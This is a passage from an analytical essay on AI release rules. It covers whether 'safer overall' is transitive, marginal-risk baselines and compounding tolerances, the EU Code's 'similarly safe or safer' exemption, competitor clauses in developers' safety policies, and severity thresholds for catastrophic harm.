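Handfield agrees with this criticism but thinks Temkin still has to say how a rational person would choose. Wlodek Rabinowicz has shown that people with cyclic preferences can lose money even if they look ahead and work backwards from the last trade, so foresight isn't enough. Another rule is to consider every outcome one could reach and choose one that is no worse than any other. In a cycle, every outcome is worse than some other, so the rule gives no guidance. Handfield illustrates this with twelve experiences, from a month of excruciating torture to a mosquito bite that lasts for years. If each were worse than some other, choosing the torture would be as reasonable as choosing anything else, which he finds absurd.

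The money pump alone is not a strong argument for transitivity. Voorhoeve defends transitivity but doubts that being exploitable in this way is enough to make someone irrational. The developer could refuse the third switch, and a relation isn't transitive just because acting on an intransitive one would lose money. But if the developer refuses, it keeps a release it believes is less safe than an available alternative. The difficulty remains even if switching is free, because the developer must choose one of three releases and believes each is less safe than one of the others.

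### Mixing good and bad experiences

Nebel finds another version of his argument more compelling than the one with a neutral first release. This version combines two spectrums. The first life has about 100 million years of mild pleasure and one year of agony. At each step, the pleasure becomes slightly more intense but lasts half as long, while the pain becomes slightly milder but lasts twice as long. The last life has three years of ecstasy and about 34 million years of mild pain.

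Someone who accepts the usual judgments about spectrums should think each life is worse than the one before, since it has much less pleasure and much more pain. They should also think the first life is bad, because no amount of mild pleasure makes up for a year of agony, and the last life is good, because no amount of mild pain outweighs three years of ecstasy. But anything worse than a bad thing is bad, so if the first life is bad, each later life is bad too, including the last. Nebel never assumes transitivity, so rejecting it doesn't solve the problem.

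One could instead deny that something worse than a bad thing must itself be bad. Temkin gives some support for this with a series of heads, much like Pummer's series, in which each head seems hairier than the one before but the last seems bald. He suggests that we use different criteria for "hairy" and "hairier than". A tiny change in the pattern of hair can decide whether a head counts as hairy, but not, by itself, which of two heads is hairier.

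Nebel doesn't find this convincing, because if extra hair can make up for a less even pattern in a comparison, it should also help determine whether a head is hairy at all. He adds that we ought to want good outcomes and prefer better ones. If something better than a good outcome might not be good, we could be right to want x and to prefer y to x without wanting y. Nebel doubts that anyone could have such strange attitudes, though he admits that none of his reasons is decisive alone.

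An evaluator would do the equivalent by approving one release as safe enough overall and refusing another that they consider safer overall. Most regulators would take that as a sign that they had made a mistake.

### Keeping transitivity within a list of options

Even if the Essentially Comparative View is correct, transitivity can still hold in a more limited form. Handfield suggests that we always state the list of available options when we call one option better than another. "Better" is then transitive if, for every fixed list, A is better than C whenever A is better than B and B is better than C. He argues that Temkin's examples don't violate this, because in them we compare each pair when only those two options are available, so the list changes each time.

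In Voorhoeve's medical example, we can save one young person from death, 10,000 people from a considerable impairment, or several billion from a very slight one. On the view he describes, we add up people's claims to help, but a claim counts only if it is strong enough compared with the strongest competing claim. We should then choose the 10,000 over the one and the billions over the 10,000. But we should choose the one over the billions, because a very slight impairment doesn't count when someone's life is at stake.

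This looks like a cycle, but Voorhoeve says that the options are not the same each time. Helping the billions when nobody's life is at stake is one option, and helping them instead of saving a life is another. The ranking from best to worst is:

1. helping the billions when no life is at stake;
2. helping the 10,000;
3. saving the one;
4. helping the billions instead of saving a life.

If all three groups need help, a life is at stake and we should help the 10,000.

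Temkin replies that, on this approach, transitivity "fails to apply" where we expected it to. We can no longer compare two options once and rely on the result whatever other options are available. Voorhoeve accepts that this is inconvenient, but doesn't think convenience is the main reason to care about transitivity. He thinks avoiding dead ends, where every option is worse than some other option, matters more. Transitivity within a fixed list of options is enough to avoid them.

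This defence would be too easy if any difference between two situations could turn one option into two. We could then remove every cycle by treating "A compared with B" and "A compared with C" as different releases, and transitivity would rule nothing out. Voorhoeve avoids this by counting only differences that the moral view itself treats as reasons for choice, such as whether a life is at stake. But A's harmful advice hurts the same people whether we compare A with B or with C, so this defence can't remove the majority cycle.

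Handfield thinks that comparative value is more likely to show that some options are incomparable than that "better" is intransitive. If we could rank all the options completely and transitively, we could number them in order, and it would look as if each had its own degree of goodness. Someone who denies that options have such degrees therefore seems to have to give up completeness or transitivity. Handfield admits that this argument may not be decisive, but he thinks completeness is easier to give up. Many philosophers already accept that some options are incomparable. People with incomplete preferences can also be led into bad trades, but they can protect themselves by keeping what they have when an offer is neither better nor worse. To protect themselves, people with cyclic preferences would sometimes have to turn down an option they prefer.

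These arguments make it more reasonable to suspect that a judgment is mistaken, or that two of the options can't be compared, than to conclude that "safer overall" is intransitive. They don't prove that it is transitive, since each depends on a principle that a determined opponent could reject.

### What an evaluator would lose

If "safer overall" formed cycles, there might be no safest release, even with perfect information. Looking for the right weights would also be a mistake, because no score could represent a relation with cycles.

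Evaluators would also no longer be able to find the best option by comparing two at a time and striking out the loser. Temkin describes someone who chooses between seven cars this way, which takes six comparisons. But striking out B because A is better makes sense only if no car C could be better than A and worse than B. Without transitivity, the buyer would have to make all 21 comparisons, and might still find that every car loses to another.

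Striking out a beaten option can lead to a less safe choice even without a cycle. Suppose A is safer than B and B is safer than C, but A and C are incomparable. Nothing beats A, but transitivity fails because it would require A to be safer than C. An evaluator who strikes out B because A beats it has no reason to choose between A and C, and might pick C even though B was safer.

This pattern matches the mere addition paradox, which Temkin also uses against transitivity. One population, in which everyone is very well off, seems better than a larger one in which everyone is less well off. The larger one seems better than a third, unequal population, which has the original people at their original level and some extra people with modest lives. But adding people whose lives are worth living doesn't seem to make things worse, so the first population doesn't seem better than the third. *Normative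 Conditional Reasoning as a Fragment of HOL* (2023) reports that, in a computer check, these judgments were consistent when "better" was assumed only to have no cycles. That assumption is weaker than transitivity but still guarantees that a finite list has at least one unbeaten option. It doesn't help with the spectrum argument, where the judgments themselves form a cycle.

In *On Larry Temkin's Rethinking the Good* (2015), Katz worries that all moral reasoning might come to a halt if Temkin is right. Horta thought that rejecting transitivity would solve nothing, and Temkin replied that a philosopher's job is to find the truth, even if some questions don't have the answers we hoped for. That reply is fair, because a relation could be intransitive even if this were inconvenient. But an evaluator still has to choose a release, and one who is unsure about transitivity can compare every pair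 on the final list before eliminating any.

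## Can release rules miss harm that grows by small steps?

Even if "safer than" is transitive, each model in a series can pass a release rule although nobody would have approved the last one at the start. Many rules let a developer release a model if it adds little risk to what already exists. "Adds little risk" is not transitive, because many small additions can add up to a large one. This problem can arise on a single harm dimension that everyone measures in the same way, whereas the spectrum argument involves a trade-off between the severity of a harm and the number of people it affects.

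### Marginal risk and the choice of baseline

Absolute risk is the total risk, while marginal risk is what a release adds to a stated baseline. *Assessing Risk Relative to Competitors* (Williams, Dreksler and colleagues, 2025), a policy brief from the Centre for the Governance of AI (GovAI), describes several possible baselines: human performance on the same tasks, the state of the world at an earlier date, the company's previous model, or a competitor's model.

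The choice of baseline can determine the result. Suppose 2% of inexperienced attackers can carry out a certain cyberattack without modern AI, and 10% can do so with a new model.

| Baseline | Attackers who succeed | What the new model adds |
|---|---|---|
| No modern AI | 2% | 8 points |
| The developer's last model | 7% | 3 points |
| The most dangerous model already available | 9% | 1 point |

If the developer's rule allows an increase of up to two points, it can release the model only by choosing the last baseline.

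*Distinguishing Pre-AI and Post-AI Baselines in Marginal Risk Reporting* (ICML workshop, 2025) calls the first of these a pre-AI baseline and the last a post-AI baseline. It reviews developers' safety policies and finds them inconsistent about which one they use. It warns that with a post-AI baseline, the risk each model adds may look acceptable while the total risk becomes unacceptable. *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management* (2026) points out that most mature safety-critical industries instead use a stable baseline to judge the risk that remains after safeguards.

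How large a step looks also depends on whether it is stated in absolute or relative terms. The new model in the table raises the attackers' success rate by one percentage point over the most dangerous available model, a relative increase of 11%. *Risk thresholds for frontier AI* (2024) recommends stating marginal risk in absolute terms, because a 5% rise in deaths from heart attacks is far worse than a 5% rise in deaths from shark attacks.

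### How small increases compound

A rule might allow each release to be up to 10% riskier than the one it replaces. If every release uses the full allowance, the risk after n releases is 1.1ⁿ times the original, or about 3.1 times after twelve releases.

| Allowed increase per release | After 4 releases | After 12 releases | After 24 releases |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 1.04 times | 1.13 times | 1.27 times |
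| 5% | 1.22 times | 1.80 times | 3.23 times |
| 10% | 1.46 times | 3.14 times | 9.85 times |

In the invented example, A fulfils 2% of disallowed cyber requests and C fulfils 6%. Twelve such steps from A lead to a model that fulfils 6.3%, which is worse than C. A developer who compared that model directly with A would reject it under the same rule.

The rule also limits the size of each increase in risk but not how often increases can happen. A single release that is 33% riskier would fail, but three releases in a row that are each 10% riskier would pass and end at the same level. A company that releases a model every month could triple the risk in a year, while one that releases every quarter could raise it by 46%.

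A rule that allows no increase doesn't have this problem, because if each release is no riskier than the one before, the last is no riskier than the first. Williams and colleagues cite a principle of this kind from European transport regulation, which says that a new system must not be more dangerous than the existing state of the art. In practice, though, measurement error can still let small increases through, because a test of 1,000 requests would usually miss a rise from 2% to 2.2%. The same test would almost certainly detect the difference between the first model and the one twelve releases later.

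These figures are the maximum a rule permits, not a forecast. New models can be safer than old ones, as GPT-6 Astra was on several of OpenAI's measures.

### "Similarly safe or safer" models in the EU Code

The safety chapter of the *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models*, by Samwald, Bengio and colleagues, has a detailed rule for comparing a model with an earlier one. AI companies can sign and follow the Code to help show that they comply with the EU's AI Act. The rule reduces a company's duties for a model that is "similarly safe or safer" than a "safe reference model". The company makes the comparison separately for each large-scale risk, such as cyberattacks or loss of control, so a model may qualify for reduced duties on one risk but not on another.

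A reference model has to meet three conditions:

- It went on the market before the chapter's publication in July 2025, or it has completed the Code's full risk assessment with an acceptable result and the EU's AI Office has received the report.
- The company knows enough about its design, capabilities, behaviour and safeguards. The Code assumes this for the company's own models, and for other models if the company has everything it would need for a full assessment, including the model's parameters.
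- The company has no other reasonable grounds to think that the model's risks are unacceptable.

The company then compares the new model with the reference model, and the new one qualifies if:

- the company foresees no materially different way in which the harm could come about;
- the new model scores no higher on relevant light-weight benchmarks, apart from a negligible margin of error;
- no known difference between the models, including in their safeguards, could foreseeably cause a material increase in risk, and the company has no other reason to expect one.

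The benchmarks measure capabilities, so a lower score counts as safer, and the second condition is a dominance test with a small tolerance. The company may also disregard minor increases in capability that don't materially increase the risk. The Code doesn't quantify "minor" or "material", so the 10% in the earlier calculation is only an illustration. The Code does require a safety margin wide enough to allow for uncertainty.

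If a model qualifies, the company doesn't need independent outside evaluators for that risk before or after release. If the model qualifies for every risk the company has identified, the company can also skip the updated report it would otherwise have to send the AI Office every six months for its most capable models.

The Code has no express rule on whether a model that qualified this way can serve as the reference for the next one. One could argue that it can, because every model must go through the full assessment before release, and the exemption from outside evaluation is part of the rules for that assessment. On this reading, a model that used the exemption has met all of the Code's requirements.

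But another passage suggests the opposite. If a reference model loses its status, the company has six months to find another one or complete the "previously exempted and/or reduced parts" of the full process for the newer model. This wording implies that a model with exemptions has not completed the full process, so it could not be a reference itself. The Code also says companies should interpret it in light of its purpose, which is to assess and reduce risk. The stricter reading therefore seems better, although the Code could settle the question with one explicit sentence.

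On the stricter reading, a newly released model can serve as a reference only after a full assessment, so the tolerance can't compound from one exempted model to the next. Models from before July 2025 can serve as references without that assessment, but this probably matters little for today's most capable models, which would score much higher than those models on the benchmarks. On the looser reading, each exempted model could serve as the reference for the next, but the company would still have to judge each risk and the overall risk acceptable before every release. How far the risk could rise would then depend on what the company counts as acceptable.

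### When a competitor's model is the baseline

Williams and colleagues looked at the safety policies that 13 organisations had published by October 2025. At least six of these policies (those of Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Meta, Microsoft and Amazon) referred explicitly or implicitly to risk relative to competitors' models.

The marginal risk section of OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* allows the company to lower its own requirements if another developer releases a highly capable model without comparable safeguards. OpenAI must first rigorously confirm the release and its lack of comparable safeguards, and judge that the change would not meaningfully increase the overall risk of severe harm. It must also announce the change and keep its safeguards more protective than the other developer's. Fortune (2025) reported criticism of this clause when the policy came out.

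Anthropic's May 2025 policy had a similar clause, with a promise to press the US government for regulation. Google DeepMind said it might adjust its security levels if a model's capabilities were not meaningfully different from those of publicly available models with weaker security. Microsoft and Amazon compared their models with tools already available, which could include other companies' models.

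Meta's test was whether a catastrophe "would not occur without this particular model". If two available models could each enable the same attack, neither would meet a literal reading of this test, because the attack could still happen with the other model. Williams and colleagues note that it is unclear how Meta applies the test.

Companies revise these policies often, so the clauses of October 2025 may not all still apply. Google DeepMind had already removed a line saying that its adoption of the safety measures might depend on whether others adopted similar ones. OpenAI's clause appears to have remained in force until at least September 2026. The Next Web's *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach* reported in August that a new version was coming. However, in *Path to Astra*, published on 1 September, OpenAI still judged its model under the Preparedness Framework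 and linked to the April 2025 update. It is unclear whether the new version will keep the clause.

To use such a clause responsibly, a company has to establish that a competitor's model is dangerous enough, that the competitor's safeguards are weaker than its own, and that moving closer to those safeguards would not raise the total risk. Judging how dangerous a model is is hard even when the company built it. When Anthropic released Claude Opus 4, it had not yet determined whether the model had crossed one of its thresholds. Comparing safeguards is hard because competitors don't reveal all of theirs.

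The third step depends on the kind of harm. For misuse, Williams and colleagues argue that the total would stay the same only if attackers know about the more dangerous model, can easily switch to it, and gain nothing by combining the two. Suppose 1,000 attackers each make one request, and a competitor's model fulfils 6% of requests while A fulfils 2%. If all the attackers use the competitor's model, A's safeguards make no difference. But if 400 of them know only about A and the rest use the competitor's model, 8 succeed with A and 36 with the competitor's model. Loosening A's safeguards to match the competitor's would raise the total from 44 to 60.

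For harmful advice, the total harm depends on how many people use the less safe models. If a second company loosens its safeguards, its users face a new risk, even though another company's users already faced it. For loss of control, two models that each have an independent 1% chance of causing a disaster have a combined chance of almost 2%, and they might make each other more dangerous.

Williams and colleagues describe two ways safety standards could erode. One careless company could trigger a sudden fall as others follow it, or many companies could each make small changes whose combined effect nobody notices. OpenAI's promise to stay more protective than the other developer gives some protection against the sudden fall. If two companies both kept this promise, they could not take turns undercutting each other, because only one of them can be the more protective, but both could still lower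 their standards in response to a third company.

The Frontier Model Forum, an association of AI developers that includes all six of these companies, acknowledges the slower kind of erosion in its report *Risk Taxonomy and Thresholds for Frontier AI Frameworks* (2025). The Forum calls this "risk creep", where several models each add too little risk to cross a threshold but together add a lot. Neither the Forum nor Williams and colleagues report a measured case of it. They base their concern on how the policies work, so it is evidence of a gap in the rules more than of harm that has already built up.

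### The case for marginal assessment

Marginal risk is often easier to estimate than absolute risk. Catastrophes are rare, so there is little data for calculating their probability, but testers can compare what people achieve with and without a model. *MARIA* (Chen, Ma and colleagues, 2025) makes a similar case for AI systems that replace an existing process. The true outcomes of the system and the process are often unknown, because they take years to appear or cost too much to check, but it may still be possible to compare the two directly.

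It also makes sense to separate the harm a release causes from harm that would happen anyway. *Risk thresholds for frontier AI* generally prefers marginal thresholds, which count only the added harm, for risks that AI makes worse, such as cyberattacks, but not for new risks, such as an AI system escaping human control. Without this distinction, a company might have to cancel a harmless release because cybercrime had risen for unrelated reasons.

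A comparison with what people already use can show that a release would reduce harm. C gives 5 harmful answers per 10,000 conversations. If one million conversations move to C from a competitor that gives 15 per 10,000, the number of harmful answers falls from 1,500 to 500. A rule that compared C only with a world without chatbots would count those 500 harmful answers but not the 1,000 that C prevents.

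The Frontier Model Forum adds that a permanently fixed standard could hold back careful developers while others proceed with weaker safeguards, and that threats change over time for reasons unrelated to AI. The first concern is serious, since a careful company that loses its customers to a careless one may not make anyone safer. But companies can also use it as an excuse. *Risk thresholds for frontier AI* warns that if companies count the risk they expect from competitors' future models, each may behave recklessly partly because it expects the others to.

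Most of these arguments support measuring added risk, but they don't require a baseline that moves with every release. A developer can measure the risk its models add compared with the world in 2023, and according to the Forum, Anthropic did this when it first assessed a model's risks before considering safeguards. Only the arguments about competitors and changing threats require an up-to-date baseline, and a developer could address them by reporting added risk against both the fixed baseline and the current one.

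### Small risks in several categories

Risks can also add up across harm dimensions within a single release. Suppose a rule rejects a model if it has a 1% or higher chance of causing a disaster in any one category, and a model has a 0.9% chance in each of three. If the risks are independent, the chance of at least one disaster is

1 − (1 − 0.009)³ ≈ 2.7%

The model passes every test, but its total risk is almost three times the limit for a single category.

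Assuming independence makes little difference to the upper end of this estimate. If the three disasters could never happen together, the chance of at least one would be exactly 2.7%. If they always happened together, it would be 0.9%. The expected number of disasters is the same in all these cases, because when disasters happen together, the lower chance of having any is offset by having more at once.

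The number of harm categories affects how strict a release rule is. A developer could split a single 2.7% cyber risk into attacks on hospitals, banks and power grids at 0.9% each, and so meet a per-category limit that the combined risk would exceed. Because there is no correct number of categories, a rule that limits each category also needs to limit the total.

The EU Code requires companies to judge whether the overall risk is acceptable, but it doesn't say how. METR's *Example Safety and Security Framework (Draft)* (2025), a template from a research organisation that tests AI models, points this out and suggests a few approaches. One is to limit the chance of a particular outcome, for example by setting a 10% yearly limit on the chance that a language model enables someone to damage critical infrastructure. Such a limit covers every route to that outcome, so dividing the routes into finer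 categories would not help a developer pass. But developers would still have to combine the risks of different outcomes.

### Can ordinary harms accumulate into a catastrophe?

The calculations so far assume that each risk stays the same whatever happens to the others. In *Two Types of AI Existential Risk* (2024), the philosopher Atoosa Kasirzadeh describes a more worrying possibility, which she calls the accumulative hypothesis. Under this hypothesis, smaller harms that people usually classify as ethical or social risks could gradually build up until they pass a critical threshold and lead to an existential catastrophe, meaning human extinction or a permanent loss of humanity's potential. The usual view is that AI would cause such a catastrophe through one sudden, decisive event.

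If she is right, a rule that covers only catastrophic capabilities could allow every release on the way to a catastrophe. A rule that treats each ordinary harm separately could also fail, because one harm may make another worse. For example, manipulation that weakens trust in public institutions could make it harder for people to respond to a cyberattack.

Kasirzadeh quotes Toby Ord as a defender of the usual view. Ord holds that a true existential catastrophe must be the decisive moment "where we failed", not a combination of events that is "bad in sum". This disagreement is partly about words, because if harms build up until society can no longer recover, Ord could call crossing that threshold the decisive moment. But it also matters in practice, because someone who looks only for dangerous single events may not monitor the harms that lead up to that threshold.

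A stronger objection is that societies repair damage. Suppose that each year AI adds one unit of social harm and society repairs 20% of the existing harm, and that collapse occurs at 10 units. The total never exceeds 5. If society repairs only 8% a year, the total approaches 12.5 and passes 10 in the twentieth year. The risk of catastrophe therefore also depends on whether the harms last and whether they weaken the institutions that repair them. Nobody has reliable figures for either, so the hypothesis is a reason to monitor ordinary harms over time, but it does not show how large the danger is.

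### Fixed baselines, cumulative limits and full reassessment

Three remedies could stop a series of small increases from going unnoticed. The table applies them to releases that are each 10% riskier than the last.

| Rule | First release that fails | Highest risk released |
|---|---|---|
| At most 10% above the last release | None | No limit |
| At most 10% above the original | 2nd | 1.10 times |
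| At most 50% above the original | 5th | 1.46 times |
| At most 50% above the original, checked at every fourth release | 8th | 1.95 times |

Comparing every new model with a fixed baseline solves the compounding problem, but the developer has to keep the original model and run it again whenever the tests change. The baseline also has to be acceptable. If the original model was already too dangerous, keeping every later model close to it does little good.

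Careful companies would find a fixed standard easier to keep if it also applied to their competitors. In late 2026, OpenAI's Sam Altman and Greg Brockman proposed shared limits on how far AI systems may exceed human abilities, according to InfoCom's *Η OpenAI προτείνει όρια και δικλίδες ασφαλείας για την υπερνοημοσύνη* (2026). A company would have to show that it had adequate safeguards each time a model was about to pass a limit. OpenAI argued that common standards would let companies keep working without putting the more careful ones at a disadvantage.

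The proposal does not settle who would enforce the limits, and it allows the limits to change as confidence in safety methods grows. It would mainly use perplexity, a measure of how well a model predicts text, alongside other evaluations. OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, acknowledged that perplexity is hard to compare between companies and misses improvements from techniques such as step-by-step reasoning. Models could therefore become more dangerous without exceeding a limit based on perplexity alone.

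On a single dimension, a cumulative limit is the same as a fixed baseline with a larger allowance. It can catch more when it covers several harms or models at once. For example, a 1% limit on the total chance of a disaster would reject the model with three risks of 0.9%. But the developer would need estimates of absolute probability, which are the hardest to obtain, and would have to decide whether disasters of different severity count equally.

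A limit for each company would also not cap the total for the industry. If each of ten companies kept its total chance of causing a disaster at 1% a year, and the risks were independent, the chance of at least one disaster would be 9.6% a year. Only a government or another common body could set a limit for all of them, and it would have to divide the allowance among them and track which models remain in use. A company can withdraw a model that runs on its own servers and free up part of its allowance, but it can't recall one whose parameters people have already downloaded.

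Periodic full reassessment takes less work because the developer can use quick comparisons most of the time, but risk can grow between checks, as the last row of the table shows. The reassessment must also apply a fixed standard. If the developer only checks whether the latest model is much worse than those on the market, it can approve the accumulated increase and let the next series of small steps start from that higher level of risk.

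The EU Code's six-monthly reports could serve as such a check, but models that qualify as "similarly safe or safer" on every risk are exempt from them. If companies could chain references, this exemption would be misplaced, because small increases are most likely to go unnoticed in a series of models that all count as similar. A developer could avoid the problem by running the quick tests on both the last model and the last fully assessed one, and doing a new full assessment once the total increase passes, say, 25%. With steps of 10%, that would happen at the third release.

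## Should a severity threshold override the total?

A fixed baseline or a cumulative limit only works if someone decides how much harm is too much. Many people think some harms are so severe that no advantage on other dimensions can make up for them, and that evaluators should stop adding up harms and advantages when such a harm is possible.

In another invented example, deployment option P has a 1 in 10,000 chance each year of enabling an attack that kills 100,000 people, and otherwise kills nobody. Option Q kills 50 people a year, one at a time, through bad medical advice. P's expected deaths are 100,000 × 1/10,000 = 10 a year, so P has the lower total, but many people would still hesitate to choose it.

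### Three kinds of override

Someone who says that the risk of a disaster should override the total may mean any of these:

- A pass/fail limit rejects every option that could kill 100,000 people at once, whatever its other results. P fails and Q passes.
- Lexical priority ranks options by their chance of such a disaster and uses other deaths only to break ties. Q has no chance of one, so it is safer.
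- A large but finite weight multiplies deaths in a disaster by some number w before adding them to the rest. P then scores 10w and Q scores 50, so Q is safer if w is more than 5.

All three can favour Q, but they disagree about other options. This table adds a version of P with half the risk and an option R that can't cause a disaster but kills 5,000 people a year.

| Option | Yearly chance of disaster | Other deaths a year | Pass/fail limit | Lexical rank | Score with w = 20 |
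|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Q | 0 | 50 | Passes | 1st | 50 |
| R | 0 | 5,000 | Passes | 2nd | 5,000 |
| P with half the risk | 1 in 20,000 | 0 | Fails | 3rd | 100 |
| P | 1 in 10,000 | 0 | Fails | 4th | 200 |

The pass/fail limit doesn't rank the options. R and Q both pass, so a developer needs another method, such as the total, to choose between them. It also fails both versions of P, although one is clearly safer. Lexical priority ranks the options, but it places R above P, even though R is certain to kill thousands of people every year.

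Only the finite weight lets enough ordinary deaths outweigh a small chance of disaster. However large the weight, P ranks as safer than Q if P's chance of disaster is low enough. That chance must be below 1 in 2,000 with no extra weight, and below 1 in 2 million with a weight of 1,000.

### Reasons to override the total

One reason for an override is that P's disaster can't be reversed and may come without warning. Q's deaths occur steadily, so a developer that monitors Q can notice the deaths and withdraw the system. If it does so after one year, Q kills 50 people in all, while ten years of P would cause about 100 expected deaths. Q then has the lower total, even without an override. A disaster could also destroy hospitals or a working government, which would make recovery harder, but an evaluator can try to include those losses in the total. Irreversibility is therefore mainly a reason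 to look further ahead when calculating the total. It supports an override only if people can't estimate the later effects or tend to leave them out.

Estimates of rare events are also unreliable. If Q really averages 50 deaths a year, about 19 years in 20 will have between 36 and 64 deaths, so a few years of records would reveal a large error. But we would need about 30,000 years without a disaster to be 95% confident that P's yearly risk is no more than 1 in 10,000, so the estimate has to come from a theory of how an attack might happen, and that theory could be wrong. If there is a 10% chance that the theory is wrong and the risk is really 1 in 100, P's expected deaths are 0.9 × 10 + 0.1 × 1,000 = 109 a year, more than twice Q's.

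This calculation includes the doubt in the total, but it requires an estimate of how likely the theory is to be wrong. Someone who cannot estimate this may do better with a severity threshold, which requires less precision, though they would still have to judge which disasters are possible.

Another common reason for a threshold is concern for the people who would suffer most, but this doesn't help to choose between P and Q, since every victim of either one dies. The idea is that someone facing death has a much stronger complaint than someone facing a small inconvenience, and perhaps no number of small complaints can outweigh it. This concern may even favour P. If both options put the same 100,000 people at risk, each person has a 1 in 10,000 chance of dying each year under P and a 1 in 2,000 chance under Q, so P is safer for everyone. Someone defending a threshold based on the number of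 deaths would have to say that losing a whole city is worse than losing the same number of people separately.

Finally, a limit is harder to argue away than an estimate. A developer that weighs each release separately can always find a reason to think the risk is a little lower, especially when a competitor is about to release. Suppose P's real risk were 1 in 1,000, or 100 expected deaths a year. Someone who wanted to release P would only have to get the estimate below 1 in 2,000 for P to look safer than Q. A limit that the developer sets before it knows which product will exceed it leaves less room for this, much as Quinn's self-torturer does better to choose a stopping point and keep to it. This is a reason to adopt a limit, but it doesn't show that Q is safer than P, and the limit can still give the wrong answer in a particular case.

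### What goes wrong when severity alone decides

A rule that rejects any option that could kill 100,000 people at once ignores how likely the disaster is. It gives these verdicts:

| Risk in a year | Expected deaths | Verdict |
|---|---|---|
| 1% chance of 99,000 deaths | 990 | Allowed |
| One-in-a-billion chance of 100,000 deaths | 0.0001 | Forbidden |

The rule allows a risk with 9.9 million times as many expected deaths as the one it forbids. Lowering the threshold to 99,000 deaths would create the same problem at 98,999. Applied literally, the rule would also forbid almost every capable model, because nobody can show that the chance of a disaster is exactly zero. Whoever applies it has to decide which chances are small enough to ignore, and it would be better to state that cutoff openly.

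Lexical priority accounts for probability, but it gives far too much weight to tiny differences in the chance of disaster. Suppose option X has a one-in-a-billion yearly chance of killing 100,000 people and otherwise kills nobody. Option Y's chance of disaster is 1% lower, but it also kills 10,000 people every year. Lexical priority ranks Y as safer, although its lower disaster risk saves only one life in a million years on average. And since two options will almost never have exactly the same chance of disaster, lesser harms will almost never affect the ranking.

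An evaluator could treat small differences in risk as ties, but this can produce cycles, as the three-point gap in cyber rates did earlier. Sorting the risks into fixed bands, such as "below one in a million", avoids the cycles, but the ranking can then depend on which side of a band's edge an estimate falls on.

A finite weight avoids these extreme results, but it creates a sudden jump if it applies only to disasters that kill at least 100,000 people. With a weight of 20, a disaster that kills 100,000 people counts as 2 million deaths, while one that kills 99,999 counts as 99,999. A smooth formula, such as counting N deaths in one disaster as N^1.2, can prevent this jump. Then 100,000 deaths count as 1 million and 99,000 count as about 988,000. P scores 100 and Q still scores 50, so Q ranks as safer. But each person who dies in a disaster that kills 100,000 then counts ten times as much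 as a person who dies alone, which may be hard to justify to the families of Q's victims.

### Why the line has to fall between similar harms

Arrhenius and Rabinowicz (2015), in *Value Superiority*, proved a result that makes it harder to avoid these problems by finding the right place for the severity threshold. Their paper is about goods, but the Center for Reducing Suffering's *Lexical views without abrupt breaks* restates the definitions for harms and notes that the proof is equivalent.

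One harm is strongly worse than another if a single case of it is worse than any number of cases of the other, and weakly worse if some number of cases of it is. If the first harm on a finite list is weakly worse than the last, and "at least as bad as" is complete and transitive, then at least one harm on the list is weakly worse than the next one.

To prove this, suppose a list has three harms, and ten cases of harm 1 are worse than any number of cases of harm 3. If those ten cases are also worse than any number of cases of harm 2, there is a break between harms 1 and 2. If not, some number of cases of harm 2, say 500, is at least as bad as the ten cases of harm 1. By transitivity, those 500 cases are worse than any number of cases of harm 3, so the break is between harms 2 and 3. Repeating the argument covers longer lists.

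We can apply this to a list of disasters that kill 100,000 people, 99,999 people, and so on down to one. Suppose someone thinks that enough disasters that kill 100,000 people each would be worse than any number of single deaths. They must then accept that somewhere on the list, enough disasters of one size are worse than any number of disasters that kill one fewer person each. For example, the break might fall between disasters that kill 63,000 people and disasters that kill 62,999. This is very hard to believe, and no other position for the break is much better. So it seems wrong to give lexical priority to disasters above a certain number of deaths.

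The break between neighbours can be less drastic than the difference between the ends of the list. Arrhenius and Rabinowicz show this with a deliberately artificial example, in which each further case of the same harm adds half as much as the one before. In terms of harms, it looks like this:

| Harm | One case | Two cases | Any number stays below |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 5 | 7.5 | 10 |
| 2 | 3 | 4.5 | 6 |
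| 3 | 2 | 3 | 4 |

One case of harm 1 is worse than any number of cases of harm 3, because it counts for 5 and cases of harm 3 never add up to more than 4. But three cases of harm 2 add up to 5.25, which is worse than one case of harm 1, and three cases of harm 3 add up to 3.5, which is worse than one case of harm 2. So no harm is strongly worse than the next one. The weak breaks remain, since two cases of harm 1 are worse than any number of cases of harm 2, and two cases of harm 2 are worse than any number of cases of harm 3.

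This only works because each further case counts for less, which violates a condition called independence. Independence requires that harm A is at least as bad as harm B if and only if replacing B with A in any collection of harms gives a collection at least as bad as the original. If independence holds, a strong difference between the ends of a list requires a strong difference between two neighbours. For example, suppose ten cases of harm 2 are at least as bad as one of harm 1, and ten of harm 3 are at least as bad as one of harm 2. Replacing each case of harm 2 with ten of harm 3 then shows that 100 cases of harm 3 are at least as bad as one of harm 1. Arrhenius and Rabinowicz also give a proof by Karsten Klint Jensen that, under independence, every weak difference is a strong one.

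Independence is plausible when the harms fall on separate people. Whether losing a leg is worse than losing a foot doesn't seem to depend on how many strangers have lost a foot elsewhere. But anyone who accepts independence and still wants a threshold has to say that a single case just above the line is worse than any number of cases just below it. Rejecting independence allows a less abrupt threshold, but further victims of the milder harm must then eventually count for almost nothing, which was also the problem with putting a ceiling on the badness of a harm.

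If some harms are incomparable, the break is weaker but remains. Arrhenius and Rabinowicz can still show that there are two harms next to each other in severity where, for some number of cases of the graver harm, no number of cases of the milder one is definitely worse.

They think we can either conclude that no harm on a list of small steps is really superior to another in this sense, or accept that superiority doesn't require a radical difference. They suggest the better response may depend on the subject. It seems odd that some number of intense pleasures could be better than any number of slightly less intense ones, but it may be less odd if a good life also includes other things, such as achievements.

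The theorem is about how bad harms are, so it applies to lexical priority more than to a pass/fail limit. A regulator can forbid risks above a certain level without believing that a harm just above it differs in kind from one just below, just as a country can set a minimum driving age without believing that people suddenly become able to drive at that age. But the regulator has to justify the limit by its effects, such as making commitments harder to evade.

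### Claims that are too small to count

A threshold can also depend on what each person stands to lose rather than the number of deaths. Many philosophers hold that preventing enough cases of paralysis can matter more than saving one life, but that preventing any number of headaches can't. This view is called limited aggregation because it adds up some harms but not others.

Voorhoeve (2014), in *How should we aggregate competing claims?*, defends a relative threshold: a claim counts only if it is strong enough compared with the strongest competing claim. On his view, a headache doesn't count against a death but may count against a sprained ankle.

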